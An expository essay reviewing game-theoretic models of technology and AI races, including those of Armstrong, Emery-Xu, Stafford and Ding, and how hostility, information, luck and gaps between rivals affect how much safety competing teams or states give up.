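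The number m sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If m = 1, the strongest possible team scores 0 when it takes every precaution, the same as the weakest possible team when it takes none. If m is much larger, cutting corners rarely lets a weak team beat a strong one.

To find the equilibrium, Armstrong and colleagues compare what a team would gain and lose by lowering its safety by a tiny amount. The team keeps cutting safety while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops where the two are equal. If even the first cut would lose it more than it gained, the team stays at total safety.

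### Teams that know nobody's strength

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the situation in AI research, where people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work. The teams have no reason to behave differently from one another, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

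If one team lowers its safety by ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/m. (The wider the range of capabilities, the less often such a small step is enough to overtake the best rival.) Each extra win replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − e), with the team's own, worth s. The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/m. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

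s = m/(en),

and the teams choose total safety if this comes to more than 1. The overall disaster risk is 1 − s.

With two teams and m = 1, the risk is zero until e reaches 0.5, then rises to 17 percent at e = 0.6, 38 percent at e = 0.8 and 50 percent at e = 1. With n teams, the risk is zero up to e = m/n, then rises steeply and flattens out. It flattens because a win is only valuable if it is safe, so as everyone's safety falls, winning is worth less and teams have less reason to cut safety further.

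This shape means that making a very hostile race slightly less hostile does little to make it safer. For two teams with m = 0.2, where recklessness counts for more than skill, lowering e from 1 to 0.9 reduces the risk from 90 percent to 89 percent, and lowering e to 0.5 still leaves a risk of 80 percent. But lowering e from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero.

The model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so none of these percentages is a forecast. If such a team caused one only a fifth of the time, two teams with m = 1 would start cutting safety at e = 0.1 instead of 0.5, and would have no precautions left by e = 0.125. The risk could never exceed 20 percent, but it would be 20 percent at almost every level of hostility, so lowering e from 1 to 0.2 would not reduce it.

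### Teams that know their own strength

A team that knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals' can choose its safety level based on x. If more capable teams always end up with higher scores, the team wins when all n − 1 rivals are less capable, which happens with probability (x/m)ⁿ⁻¹. The added risk from lowering its safety by ε reduces its expected payoff by ε times this probability.

Each extra win is again worth se. How many extra wins the team gets depends on how tightly the rivals' scores are bunched. If safety rises with capability at a rate of s′, scores rise at a rate of only 1 − s′, so an extra ε of score takes the team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′) higher than its own. The gain and the loss are equal when

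se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′),

and the solution is a straight line,

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1.

Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have the least to lose. A weak team wins only if every rival is even weaker, so its own lack of precautions will rarely hurt it. A strong team expects to win, and would then have to live with the level of safety it chose.

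Under this rule, s approaches x instead of 1 as e approaches zero, so two teams that barely mind losing still face a one-in-three risk of disaster when m = 1. This happens because a team with almost no chance of winning will give up its precautions if it even slightly prefers victory. A slightly stronger team must then cut its own safety or risk letting a reckless team win, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn.

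### Teams that know everyone's strength

If all capabilities are public, only the two strongest teams matter. Call the gap between their capabilities Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e). It will not try to overtake as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that

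s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses a safety of Δ/e, or total safety if its lead is larger than e. For example, with a lead of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it lost to a leader with a safety of 0.4.

How much safety teams give up here depends on the gap between their capabilities, not on how capable they are. Even two highly capable teams give up all their safety if their capabilities are exactly equal.

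The strongest team wins regardless of what the teams know, just as it would have if every team had chosen total safety. The teams' corner-cutting therefore adds risk without changing which team wins.

### When is secrecy safer?

For two teams with m = 1, averaging over all the capabilities they might have gives these overall disaster risks:

| Hostility | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
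|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The formulas for the columns are 1 − 1/(2e) (zero if e is below 0.5), 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)) and e − e²/3.

Armstrong and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that risk rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The table only partly supports this. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are safest, but teams that know everyone's capabilities are never at greater risk than teams that know only their own, and at low hostility they are much safer.

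Auction theory explains the tie at e = 1. At that level, a losing team gets nothing and the winning team gets its safety, which is its capability minus its score. The same payoffs arise in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, if capability is the value of the object and the score is the bid. The average price in such an auction is the same whether or not the bidders know each other's valuations, so average safety is the same too. The tie holds for any number of teams if m is at most 1.

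If m is larger, whether public or private information is safer depends on hostility (e). At m = 1.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 0.30 if all capabilities are public and 0.33 if each team knows only its own. At e = 1, the risk is 0.52 with public information and 0.50 with private. The two risks are equal when e is about 0.85.

Hostility (e) does more harm under public information because the lead a team needs for total safety equals e, so it doubles when e rises from 0.5 to 1. Under private information, the capability a team in a two-team race needs for total safety rises only from 1.5 to 2.

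Skill also affects whether private or public information is safer. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. With public information, a close race is enough to make the winner dangerous. As m grows, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than closely matched pairs do, so private information becomes relatively safer. At m = 3, it is safer than public information for any e above about 0.15.

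Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and hostility is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This is a serious drawback because they recommend secrecy even in the most hostile races, where trust is most needed.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. With m = 1 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises it from 0 to 60 percent if nobody's capability is known, from 56 to 72 percent if each team knows only its own, and from 42 to 67 percent if all are public. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot (m = 4), the same change lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

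### Adding luck to the race

The 2016 journal version of the paper is careful about its practical lessons. Armstrong and colleagues offer them on the condition that the results persist in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested this by dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states compete, and a state's chance of winning is

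1/(1 + exp(−k × lead)),

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and k is the decisiveness of the race. This is the logistic contest success function. It depends on the difference between the scores, whereas Polborn's version depends on their ratio. At k = 0, the race is a coin toss. As k grows, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' certain winner.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when nobody is sure how to build the technology, and high when the technology is an improved version of something that already exists. Roussel and colleagues use the same function in their model of a moratorium. Their main case corresponds to k = 10, and they describe reducing k to 5 as doubling the technological uncertainty.

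If neither state knows any capabilities, luck simply reduces what a state can gain by cutting corners. The equilibrium becomes

s = m/(2eB),

where B is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with decisiveness and reaches 1 when there is no luck at all. For m = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Decisiveness (k) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Hostility at which states start to cut safety | Risk at e = 1 |
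|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | Above 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| No luck | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At k = 2, even two states that consider losing as bad as disaster take every precaution, because dropping some would hardly improve their chances of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know no one's capability or only their own, more decisiveness always means more risk (unless the risk is zero). With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when the best score always wins than when the race is pure luck. In their simulations of the public case, the risk climbs steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once k, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 20.

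A little luck can be worse than none under public information because it gives the less careful state a chance to win. In the limit without luck, if e is 0.9 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader's safety is 0.22 and the laggard's is only 0.02. Their scores are level, but the laggard never wins in this limit, whereas it sometimes wins when there is a little luck.

Including luck also removes the odd result for private information. As e approaches zero in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states choose total safety, as one would expect of states that hardly care who wins. The one-in-three risk therefore came from assuming that even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and it should not be taken as a warning about friendly races.

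Emery-Xu and colleagues see the effect of rising decisiveness in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It greatly increased its spending and later went ahead with the first test despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which made the prospect of Germany winning the race much worse. Both e and k probably rose, and we can't tell from this history which mattered more.

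### Why information is not always dangerous

Learning a rival's capability can make a state more or less careful. If the two discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of catching up, and the leader can be careful with little risk of losing its lead. If they discover that they are close, both have a reason to neglect safety.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are as dangerous as possible because any lead wins the whole prize. When luck also affects who wins, two evenly matched states gain much less from a small cut in safety, so both become more careful as decisiveness falls. Risk falls more slowly when each state knows only its own capability. Much of the danger then comes from states that know they are weak, and the gap between the two scores is usually larger, so a small change in decisiveness has little effect on either state's chance of winning.

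Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with m = 1.44 and e = 0.9. When luck plays no part in the race, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 0.49 for both public and private information. When luck does play a part, public information is safer if k is below about 6, and private information is safer above that. At k = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 percent chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues' general warning about information holds in a narrower form. Knowing a rival's strength raises the risk when hostility is high and the race is decisive, and lowers it when the race is less decisive. Knowing no one's capability, including one's own, is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues think that real states nearly always have some idea of their own capability. If they are right, the practical choice is between private and public information,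 and the general warning doesn't help states make it.

This also affects the case for a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues expect, in line with Armstrong and colleagues, that states would find it easier to agree to a mutual pause if they were less sure who was ahead. But in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that kind of uncertainty can make a race more dangerous if decisiveness is low.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues collect are suggestive:

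| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear weapons: little reaction from rivals | Intercontinental missiles: a rapid build-up |
| **Capabilities public** | The space race: a rapid response to Sputnik | The nuclear non-proliferation treaty: most states stay out |

In 1957 the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that proof of the real Soviet capability might have prevented the build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated a close competitor's capability, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa kept its weapons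 programme secret and did not set off a race.

The cases don't fit the model very well, though. They mostly show how fast states built things and give little evidence of which precautions they dropped. The American mistake about missiles fits especially badly, because states in the model always know the true odds of facing a strong rival, even if they don't know whether they face one. Modeling a state that believes a false boast would require a different model, even if better information turns out to be the remedy in both.

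### When the loser's carelessness counts too

So far, only the winner has been able to cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety matter, since a state may run dangerous tests and still come second. The chance of avoiding disaster becomes

g × (winner's safety) + (1 − g) × (loser's safety),

where g is the winner's share of the responsibility, between a half and 1.

When neither state knows any capabilities, making the loser partly responsible for safety multiplies a state's loss from cutting corners by 1 − e(1 − g). This is because part of a state's safety now matters only if the rival wins, and a hostile state values survival less in that case. With m = 1, e = 1 and no luck, equal responsibility (g = 0.5) raises the risk from 50 percent to 75 percent. It also means that states start cutting safety at a hostility of 0.4 rather than 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues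 call this a public-good effect. In their simulations of public information, risk also rises as the loser's share grows.

This seems to contradict the earlier example of two firms, where a second reckless firm added to the danger and so each firm had a reason not to join a rush, but the risks combine differently here. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the two shares of responsibility always add up to 1, so a larger share for the loser means a smaller share for the winner. If the loser's tests added to the danger from the winner's, a state would have more reason to be careful with its own tests, at least when e is below 1. Which version is right depends on the technology. Two laboratories that each handle a dangerous virus create two separate risks of a leak, which is closer to the example of the two firms.

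In all of Emery-Xu and colleagues' information scenarios, safety stays the same or falls as hostility rises. Under public information, risk rises steeply with hostility and then levels off, much as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' formula for ignorant teams. If the race is highly decisive or the loser's share is large, the risk is close to its maximum even at fairly low levels of hostility, and the two conditions together are worse than either alone.

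Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They suggest that democracies mind more than autocracies, based on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. Since e measures how bad losing is relative to disaster, a state that minds disaster less has a higher e. That state cuts more safety, and its rival responds by cutting more too. A democracy would therefore be less careful against an autocracy than against another democracy. The claim about democracies is a guess about technology races based on evidence from wars, but the result about rivals doesn't depend on it.

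### Choosing what to reveal

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model fixes in advance what each state knows. In practice, competitors choose what to publish, and even a safety warning can reveal their progress. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while defenders fixed the vulnerabilities. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model with this ability.

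*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A warning helps defenders reduce the danger. But advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so a rival may also take a warning as a sign that it is falling behind, and speed up in response. The rival could not react this way in the races above, where everyone chooses once and, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, the question of watching a rival's moves does not arise.

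An advanced laboratory loses more than a less advanced one if its rival speeds up, so it more often keeps quiet about evidence of danger. The rival knows this and treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a compulsory one. Suppose that 60 percent of the laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it is at least 40 percent sure its competitor is advanced. Sending a warning is worth 1.4 to a laboratory, minus a preparation cost that varies at random between 0 and 5. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1.

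In equilibrium, 8 percent of the advanced laboratories and 18 percent of the others publish their evidence, and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If the rival sped up after every warning, advanced laboratories would stop publishing, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

Now suppose a subsidy doubles the value of a warning to 2.8. Twice as many laboratories of each kind publish, but the rival now speeds up after every warning, so accelerations quadruple. Advanced laboratories still issue 40 percent of the warnings. An observer who counted the warnings and checked their contents would see twice as much openness but no sign of the extra racing.

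In Ding's model, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident, even though they provoke the rival, if a laboratory's only reason to publish is to prevent an accident that would also harm itself. Because the laboratory would suffer from any accident the rival's haste caused, it publishes only when the warning prevents more danger than it creates. A subsidy removes that safeguard, because the laboratory may then publish for the money. If the laboratory has little to lose from an accident, some subsidy still reduces the risk, but only up to a limit.

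## Is the leader or the laggard more dangerous?

When each state chooses only once, a state that is behind must either accept its position or cut corners. In a longer race it can also wait, learn more and try to catch up. Stafford and colleagues model this option and find that a race with a clear leader can be safer or more dangerous than a tied one, depending mainly on how hostile the states are and how well the laggard's technology works. Their paper has circulated as a preliminary draft since November 2022, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited the draft in September 2026.

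### The rules of the race

In each period, both states see each other's level of knowledge (1, 2 or 3) and then simultaneously choose whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys fully uses the most powerful version it can build. Only a state at level 2 can deploy partially, using the weaker version that it understands better.

Full deployment causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and partial deployment with a smaller probability δ₁. A level 1 version fails harmlessly with probability σ₁, and a level 2 version with a smaller probability σ₂. Otherwise, the state wins. The table uses the values from one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, with σ₁ set to 0.86, which is within the range their assumptions allow.

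| Knowledge | Deployment | Disaster | Harmless failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Full | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Level 2 | Partial | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| Level 2 | Full | 11% | 75% | 14% |

The state that deploys the more powerful version goes first. If it fails, the other state gets its turn in the same period. If both deploy equally powerful versions, a coin toss decides who goes first. The order matters because a victory or a disaster ends the race.

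If the race continues, each state has a probability α of moving up one level before the next period. In the example α is 1 percent, so moving up a level takes 100 periods on average. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer fail or cause a disaster, so it deploys and wins at once. If both states reach level 3 together, each has an even chance of winning.

The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, and they do not shrink with time. A state therefore loses nothing by waiting unless its rival ends the race first.

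Stafford and colleagues look for equilibria in which each state's choice depends only on the two states' current levels of knowledge, and in which both states would behave alike in the same position. If there are several, they use the one with the lowest overall disaster risk. They then compare a tie, in which both states are at level 2, with a gap, in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1.

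### When do tied states stop waiting?

If two tied states both wait, one of them eventually masters the technology and wins safely. Each is equally likely to win, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each.

Suppose one of them deploys partially for a single period and then goes back to waiting. It causes a disaster with probability δ₁, and with probability σ₁ it fails and is back where it started, with an expected payoff of −e/2. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. The attempt is therefore worth −δ₁ − σ₁e/2, which is better than −e/2 when

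e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁.

Stafford and colleagues use "low-tech performance" for 1 − σ₁, the chance that deploying a level 1 version ends the race in victory or disaster. In the example this chance is 0.14, so tied states start to deploy when e passes 0.02/0.14, or about 0.14.

The same threshold follows if e is the largest chance of disaster that a player would accept to avoid certain defeat. When partial deployment ends the race, the chance that it ends in disaster is 1 in 14, or about 7 percent. A tied state that waits faces only an even chance of defeat, so it accepts half as much risk. It therefore deploys if e/2 is more than 1/14.

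Above the line, both states deploy partially in every period until the race ends. The overall disaster risk is 6.8 percent and does not rise further with hostility, because even very hostile states gain too little from full deployment. Switching from partial to full deployment would raise a state's chance of causing a disaster on its turn from 1 to 11 percent. In return, the state would be sure of going first, but its chance of winning on that turn would rise only from 13 to 14 percent.

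In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know they are equally capable give up all safety. Tied states in the model discussed here keep some safety because a state that gets ahead of its rival still needs its technology to work.

### Why a capable laggard gambles

If the laggard in the example deploys, it has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A hostile enough laggard deploys despite these poor odds.

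Suppose that the laggard is certain to lose if it waits, so that waiting is worth −e. Winning would improve its payoff by e, while a disaster would worsen it by only 1 − e. The bet pays if

0.03e > 0.11(1 − e),

which means that e must be above 0.11/0.14, or about 0.79. At e = 0.8, a victory is worth 0.8 more to the laggard than defeat, and a disaster is only 0.2 worse.

In symbols, this condition is e(1 − σ₁) > δ₀. It is approximate because a waiting laggard might catch up and a leader that deploys might cause a disaster itself. In the example, the exact figure is still about 0.79. Stafford and colleagues do not give a formula for this threshold, but they prove that it exists under certain conditions and that e(1 − σ₁) must be between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁ when the laggard starts to deploy. In the example, those limits are 0.02 and 0.15, and the laggard starts at about 0.11.

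If the laggard catches up to level 2 knowledge, it can deploy a version that is just as likely to end the race but causes a disaster 1 percent of the time instead of 11 percent. Closing the gap can therefore make a very hostile race safer.

The exact thresholds for the example divide the range of hostility as follows.

| Hostility | Leader | Laggard | Tied states | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
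|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | Waits | Waits | Deploy partially | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | Deploys partially | Waits | Deploy partially | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Above 0.79 | Deploys partially | Deploys fully | Deploy partially | 41% | 6.8% |

Stafford and colleagues combine the two middle rows into one region, where a tie is riskier than a gap. The difference is tiny in most of that region. About 7 percent of the attempts that end the race are disasters, whichever state makes them, so one state deploying partially is almost as likely to end the race with a disaster as two are. Above 0.79, the gap is six times as risky as the tie.

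If Polborn is right that almost nobody would accept a 50 percent chance of death for any prize, few players would reach the threshold of e = 0.79 when the disaster is fatal. But the threshold depends on the technology. If the laggard's version won 39 percent of the time and caused a disaster 11 percent of the time, the threshold would be roughly 0.11/0.5, or 0.22.

### Why a hopeless laggard gives up

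A laggard with very poor technology waits no matter how hostile it is. In the example, this happens when low-tech performance is below about 0.114. Deploying would then give the laggard less than a 0.4 percent chance of winning and carry the same 11 percent chance of disaster, so it isn't worthwhile at any hostility level e below 1.

Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. The runner most tempted to take a shortcut is behind but still close enough for it to work. Neck-and-neck runners have a good chance of winning honestly, and a runner who is far behind accepts defeat.

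When a hopeless laggard improves, the race can therefore become much more dangerous before it becomes safer. Suppose e is 0.9 and the laggard would win 0.2 percent of the time if it deployed. It waits, and the overall risk is about 8 percent. If better low-tech versions raise its chance of winning to 3 percent, the laggard starts to deploy and the risk jumps to 41 percent. Catching up completely would bring the risk down to 6.8 percent.

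Stafford and colleagues worry about a world where states can no longer keep secrets from each other. Leaked knowledge could bring some capable laggards level with the leader, which would make them more careful, but it could also turn hopeless laggards into capable ones.

They also consider what a third country should do if the United States and China become more hostile while one of them leads in some autonomous weapon. It could help the laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution against relying on either policy and suggest that reducing hostility or dissuading both sides from deploying might work better. Either kind of help also requires the third country to know roughly how far behind the laggard is, since the wrong amount could create the most dangerous case.

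### Why the leader may hurry

A gambling laggard also gives the leader a reason to deploy. The leader suffers from any disaster the laggard causes, and one way to prevent it is to win first. In the example with e = 0.8, deploying partially instead of waiting for one period improves the leader's payoff by about 0.003 if the laggard is waiting and by about 0.06 if the laggard is gambling.

In the example, the leader deploys partially whether the laggard waits or gambles. It would take a bigger risk if its most powerful version worked better. Suppose full deployment gave the leader a 21 percent chance of winning instead of 14 percent, with the same 11 percent chance of disaster. The leader would still deploy partially against a laggard that waited, but it would deploy fully against one that gambled. Full deployment guarantees the leader the first turn and makes that turn more likely to end the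 race.

The next table shows how each of these races ends when e = 0.8. The top row is only for comparison, because a laggard this hostile would not wait.

| | Leader wins | Laggard wins | Leader causes disaster | Laggard causes disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard waits | 90.7% | 2.5% | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Laggard gambles | 47.9% | 11.4% | 3.5% | 37.3% |
| Laggard gambles, leader has the better version | 51.2% | 5.4% | 25.8% | 17.6% |

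If the laggard waits, almost all the danger comes from the leader, since only the leader is deploying. Once the laggard gambles, most of the danger comes from the laggard. But if the leader can pre-empt that gamble by deploying a powerful version first, the leader becomes the more likely cause of a disaster, even though it would have been careful against a patient rival. Someone who looked only at who caused the accidents would then mostly blame the leader and overlook that it hurried because the laggard might gamble.

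The first two rows show that the gamble raises the laggard's expected payoff only from −0.793 to −0.790, while the leader's falls from −0.09 to −0.50. Because the laggard gains so little from the gamble, a small reward for waiting would be enough to stop it, if the leader could make a credible offer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint.

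Stafford and colleagues see a parallel with preventive war, in which a state attacks early because it expects its position to worsen. They suggest that Russia's development of tactical nuclear weapons may be an example of a state that fears falling behind and adopts a riskier strategy, though they don't examine the case in detail.

### Does a laggard have to win to cause a disaster?

Other models give different answers about gaps and ties, mainly because they make different assumptions about whose technology is dangerous.

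In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with public capabilities and no luck, the laggard is less careful than the leader but always loses. Its recklessness matters only because it forces the leader to be less careful. A larger gap between the two either makes this race safer or leaves its risk unchanged.

Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases, which they call subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Suppose that losing is worth nothing and that the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 percent. The paper's formulas imply that the laggard races if e is above about 0.20, and that the leader pauses at every level of hostility. A winner that raced causes a disaster 15 percent of the time, so the overall risk of disaster is 15 percent of 18 percent, or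 less than 3 percent.

Two equal states in the same model can both pause if e is below about 0.39 and they trust each other. Above that, both race and the risk is 15 percent. A gap is therefore riskier than a tie at moderate hostility, at least if the equal states trust each other, and less risky at high hostility. This is the reverse of the pattern in Stafford and colleagues' model.

The models disagree because Roussel and colleagues assume that a laggard can do harm only if it wins, which it rarely does. In Stafford and colleagues' example, a laggard's deployment is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win the race. Which assumption is better depends on the technology. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory that was never going to produce a useful weapon, and Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times.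 Roussel and colleagues' assumption would better fit a technology that is dangerous only when it works as a powerful weapon.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh make the hazard depend only on the more advanced firm, so a follower can develop at full speed without adding any danger until it overtakes the leader. The follower can still affect the leader's behaviour, because a leader that pauses gives up part of its lead. Their model has no equivalent of the laggard's desperate deployment, since the follower's weaker technology never adds to the hazard.

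### Private disasters, imperfect mastery and a third state

Many accidents harm mainly the state that deployed the technology. During the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. Stafford and colleagues give this as an example of a private disaster and extend their model to cover such cases.

If disasters are private, harming only the state that causes them, the leader no longer needs to deploy early to prevent an accident by the laggard. But each state's victory still harms the other, and this is enough to make both take risks that leave them worse off than if they could commit to being careful. Stafford and colleagues again find that a tie is safer than a gap when hostility and low-tech performance are both high. The laggard can still find a risky bet attractive even if nobody else would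 be harmed, because its choice depends on how it ranks victory, defeat and its own disaster. In an experiment with private risks, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, found that participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

Another extension drops the assumption that level 3 is perfectly safe. Full deployment is then as dangerous at level 3 as at the lower levels, though it is more likely to succeed. States have less reason to wait, since mastery no longer guarantees a safe victory. This version also allows a gap of two levels. Stafford and colleagues find that the wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow gap or a tie when hostility and low-tech performance are both high. If either is low, the wide gap is the safest of the three.

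A race among three states can have one leader and two laggards, two leaders and one laggard, or a three-way tie. One leader with two laggards is safest when hostility or low-tech performance is fairly low, and the three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either, so risk does not always rise or fall steadily as laggards catch up. Stafford and colleagues support these findings with numerical examples.

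### How far the result holds

The comparison between gaps and ties does not hold for every technology. Stafford and colleagues prove that it holds when partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment is moderately risky, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. If full deployment were much riskier, even a desperate laggard would wait, and if it were much safer, tied states would deploy fully too. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Stafford and colleagues calculate that the same pattern appears over a wide range of other values.

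A tie can even be safer when every state always deploys fully. This happens if both full and partial deployment carry little risk, and hostility and low-tech performance are high enough. Two states at level 2 are more likely than a leader and a laggard to win or master the technology before anyone causes a disaster.

These results are a best case because they assume the equilibrium with the least risk. In the example, if e is above about 0.97, two tied states will deploy partially if each expects the other to, and the risk is the usual 6.8 percent. But full deployment is also an equilibrium. If each state expects it of the other, the risk is 43 percent, which makes a tie about as dangerous as a gap. Stafford and colleagues find that the difference between the best and worst equilibria is largest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because states then hold back only if they expect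 their rivals to do the same. Closing the gap between laggard and leader therefore doesn't guarantee that either will be careful.

The fixed speed of learning is another serious limitation. Real states that fall behind can spend more on research, steal knowledge or give up. Stafford and colleagues expect that if states could choose how hard to work, effort and corner-cutting would peak when the laggard was about to drop out, but they leave that model for future work.

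Learning is also very slow in the example. A leader that deploys partially while the laggard waits usually wins within a few periods, and the laggard has about a 5 percent chance of catching up before the race ends. The comparison is therefore mostly between races that start with a gap and races that start with a tie, and it is less informative about long races in which the laggard gradually closes in.

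More hostility never lowers the minimum risk in the model, but it often leaves it unchanged. In the example, reducing e from 1 to 0.8 has no effect on the risk from a gap. Reducing it from 0.8 to 0.75 cuts that risk from 41 to 6.7 percent, because the laggard stops gambling, and reducing it further to 0.2 has no effect. Some of these jumps would probably be smoother if states could choose any level of safety, as they can in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Hostility is unusual among the model's parameters because it affects risk in a consistent direction, whereas even making the technology safer can raise the overall risk.

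## Can a safer technology make a hostile race riskier?

Making a technology safer can make a race riskier overall. Each deployment becomes less likely to cause a disaster, but players may start deploying versions that they would otherwise have held back, and this can more than cancel out the safety benefit. Taking more dangerous actions because each action has become safer is called risk compensation. The classic example, which Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* recounts, is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously.

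### Two thresholds

Stafford and colleagues demonstrate this by varying δ₀, the probability that full deployment causes a disaster, while holding everything else fixed. Partial deployment causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and wins 45 percent of the time. Full deployment by a state at level 2 almost always ends the race, because it fails harmlessly only 5 percent of the time. States learn much faster than in the earlier example, with a 25 percent chance of moving up a level each period.

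If two tied states with e = 0.3 both deploy partially, the overall disaster risk is 8.7 percent and each state's expected payoff is −0.224. A state that switches to full deployment gets the first turn, and its expected payoff is −δ₀ − 0.014, where the 0.014 allows for the small chance that it fails and its rival gets a turn. Switching therefore gives a higher payoff if δ₀ is below 0.21. The rival can make the same calculation, so both deploy fully.

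Suppose that research lowers δ₀ from 22 to 20 percent. The overall risk rises from 8.7 to 21 percent, and each state's expected payoff falls to −0.329, so the safer technology leaves both states worse off. To bring the overall risk back to 8.7 percent, researchers would have to lower δ₀ to about 8.3 percent.

Stafford and colleagues' first proposition generalises this result for tied states. If partial deployment is safe enough and low-tech performance is neither too high nor too low, the lowest equilibrium risk rises with δ₀ until δ₀ reaches a threshold. The risk then drops and stays constant at higher values of δ₀, because neither state needs to deploy fully.

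They find the same pattern numerically when one state is ahead. The next table gives the overall disaster risk, calculated from their model, for a race that starts with a leader and a laggard.

| Risk of full deployment (δ₀) | Overall risk at e = 0.3 | Overall risk at e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 10% | 21% |
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 30% | 4% | 32% |
| 32% | 4% | 11% |
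| 40% | 4% | 8% |

At e = 0.3, both states always deploy fully if δ₀ is below about 17 percent. Above that, the laggard can hold back, and the leader then deploys only partially unless the laggard catches up. A still safer equilibrium exists when δ₀ is a little above 20 percent. In it, the leader waits too, and the states deploy only partially if they become tied.

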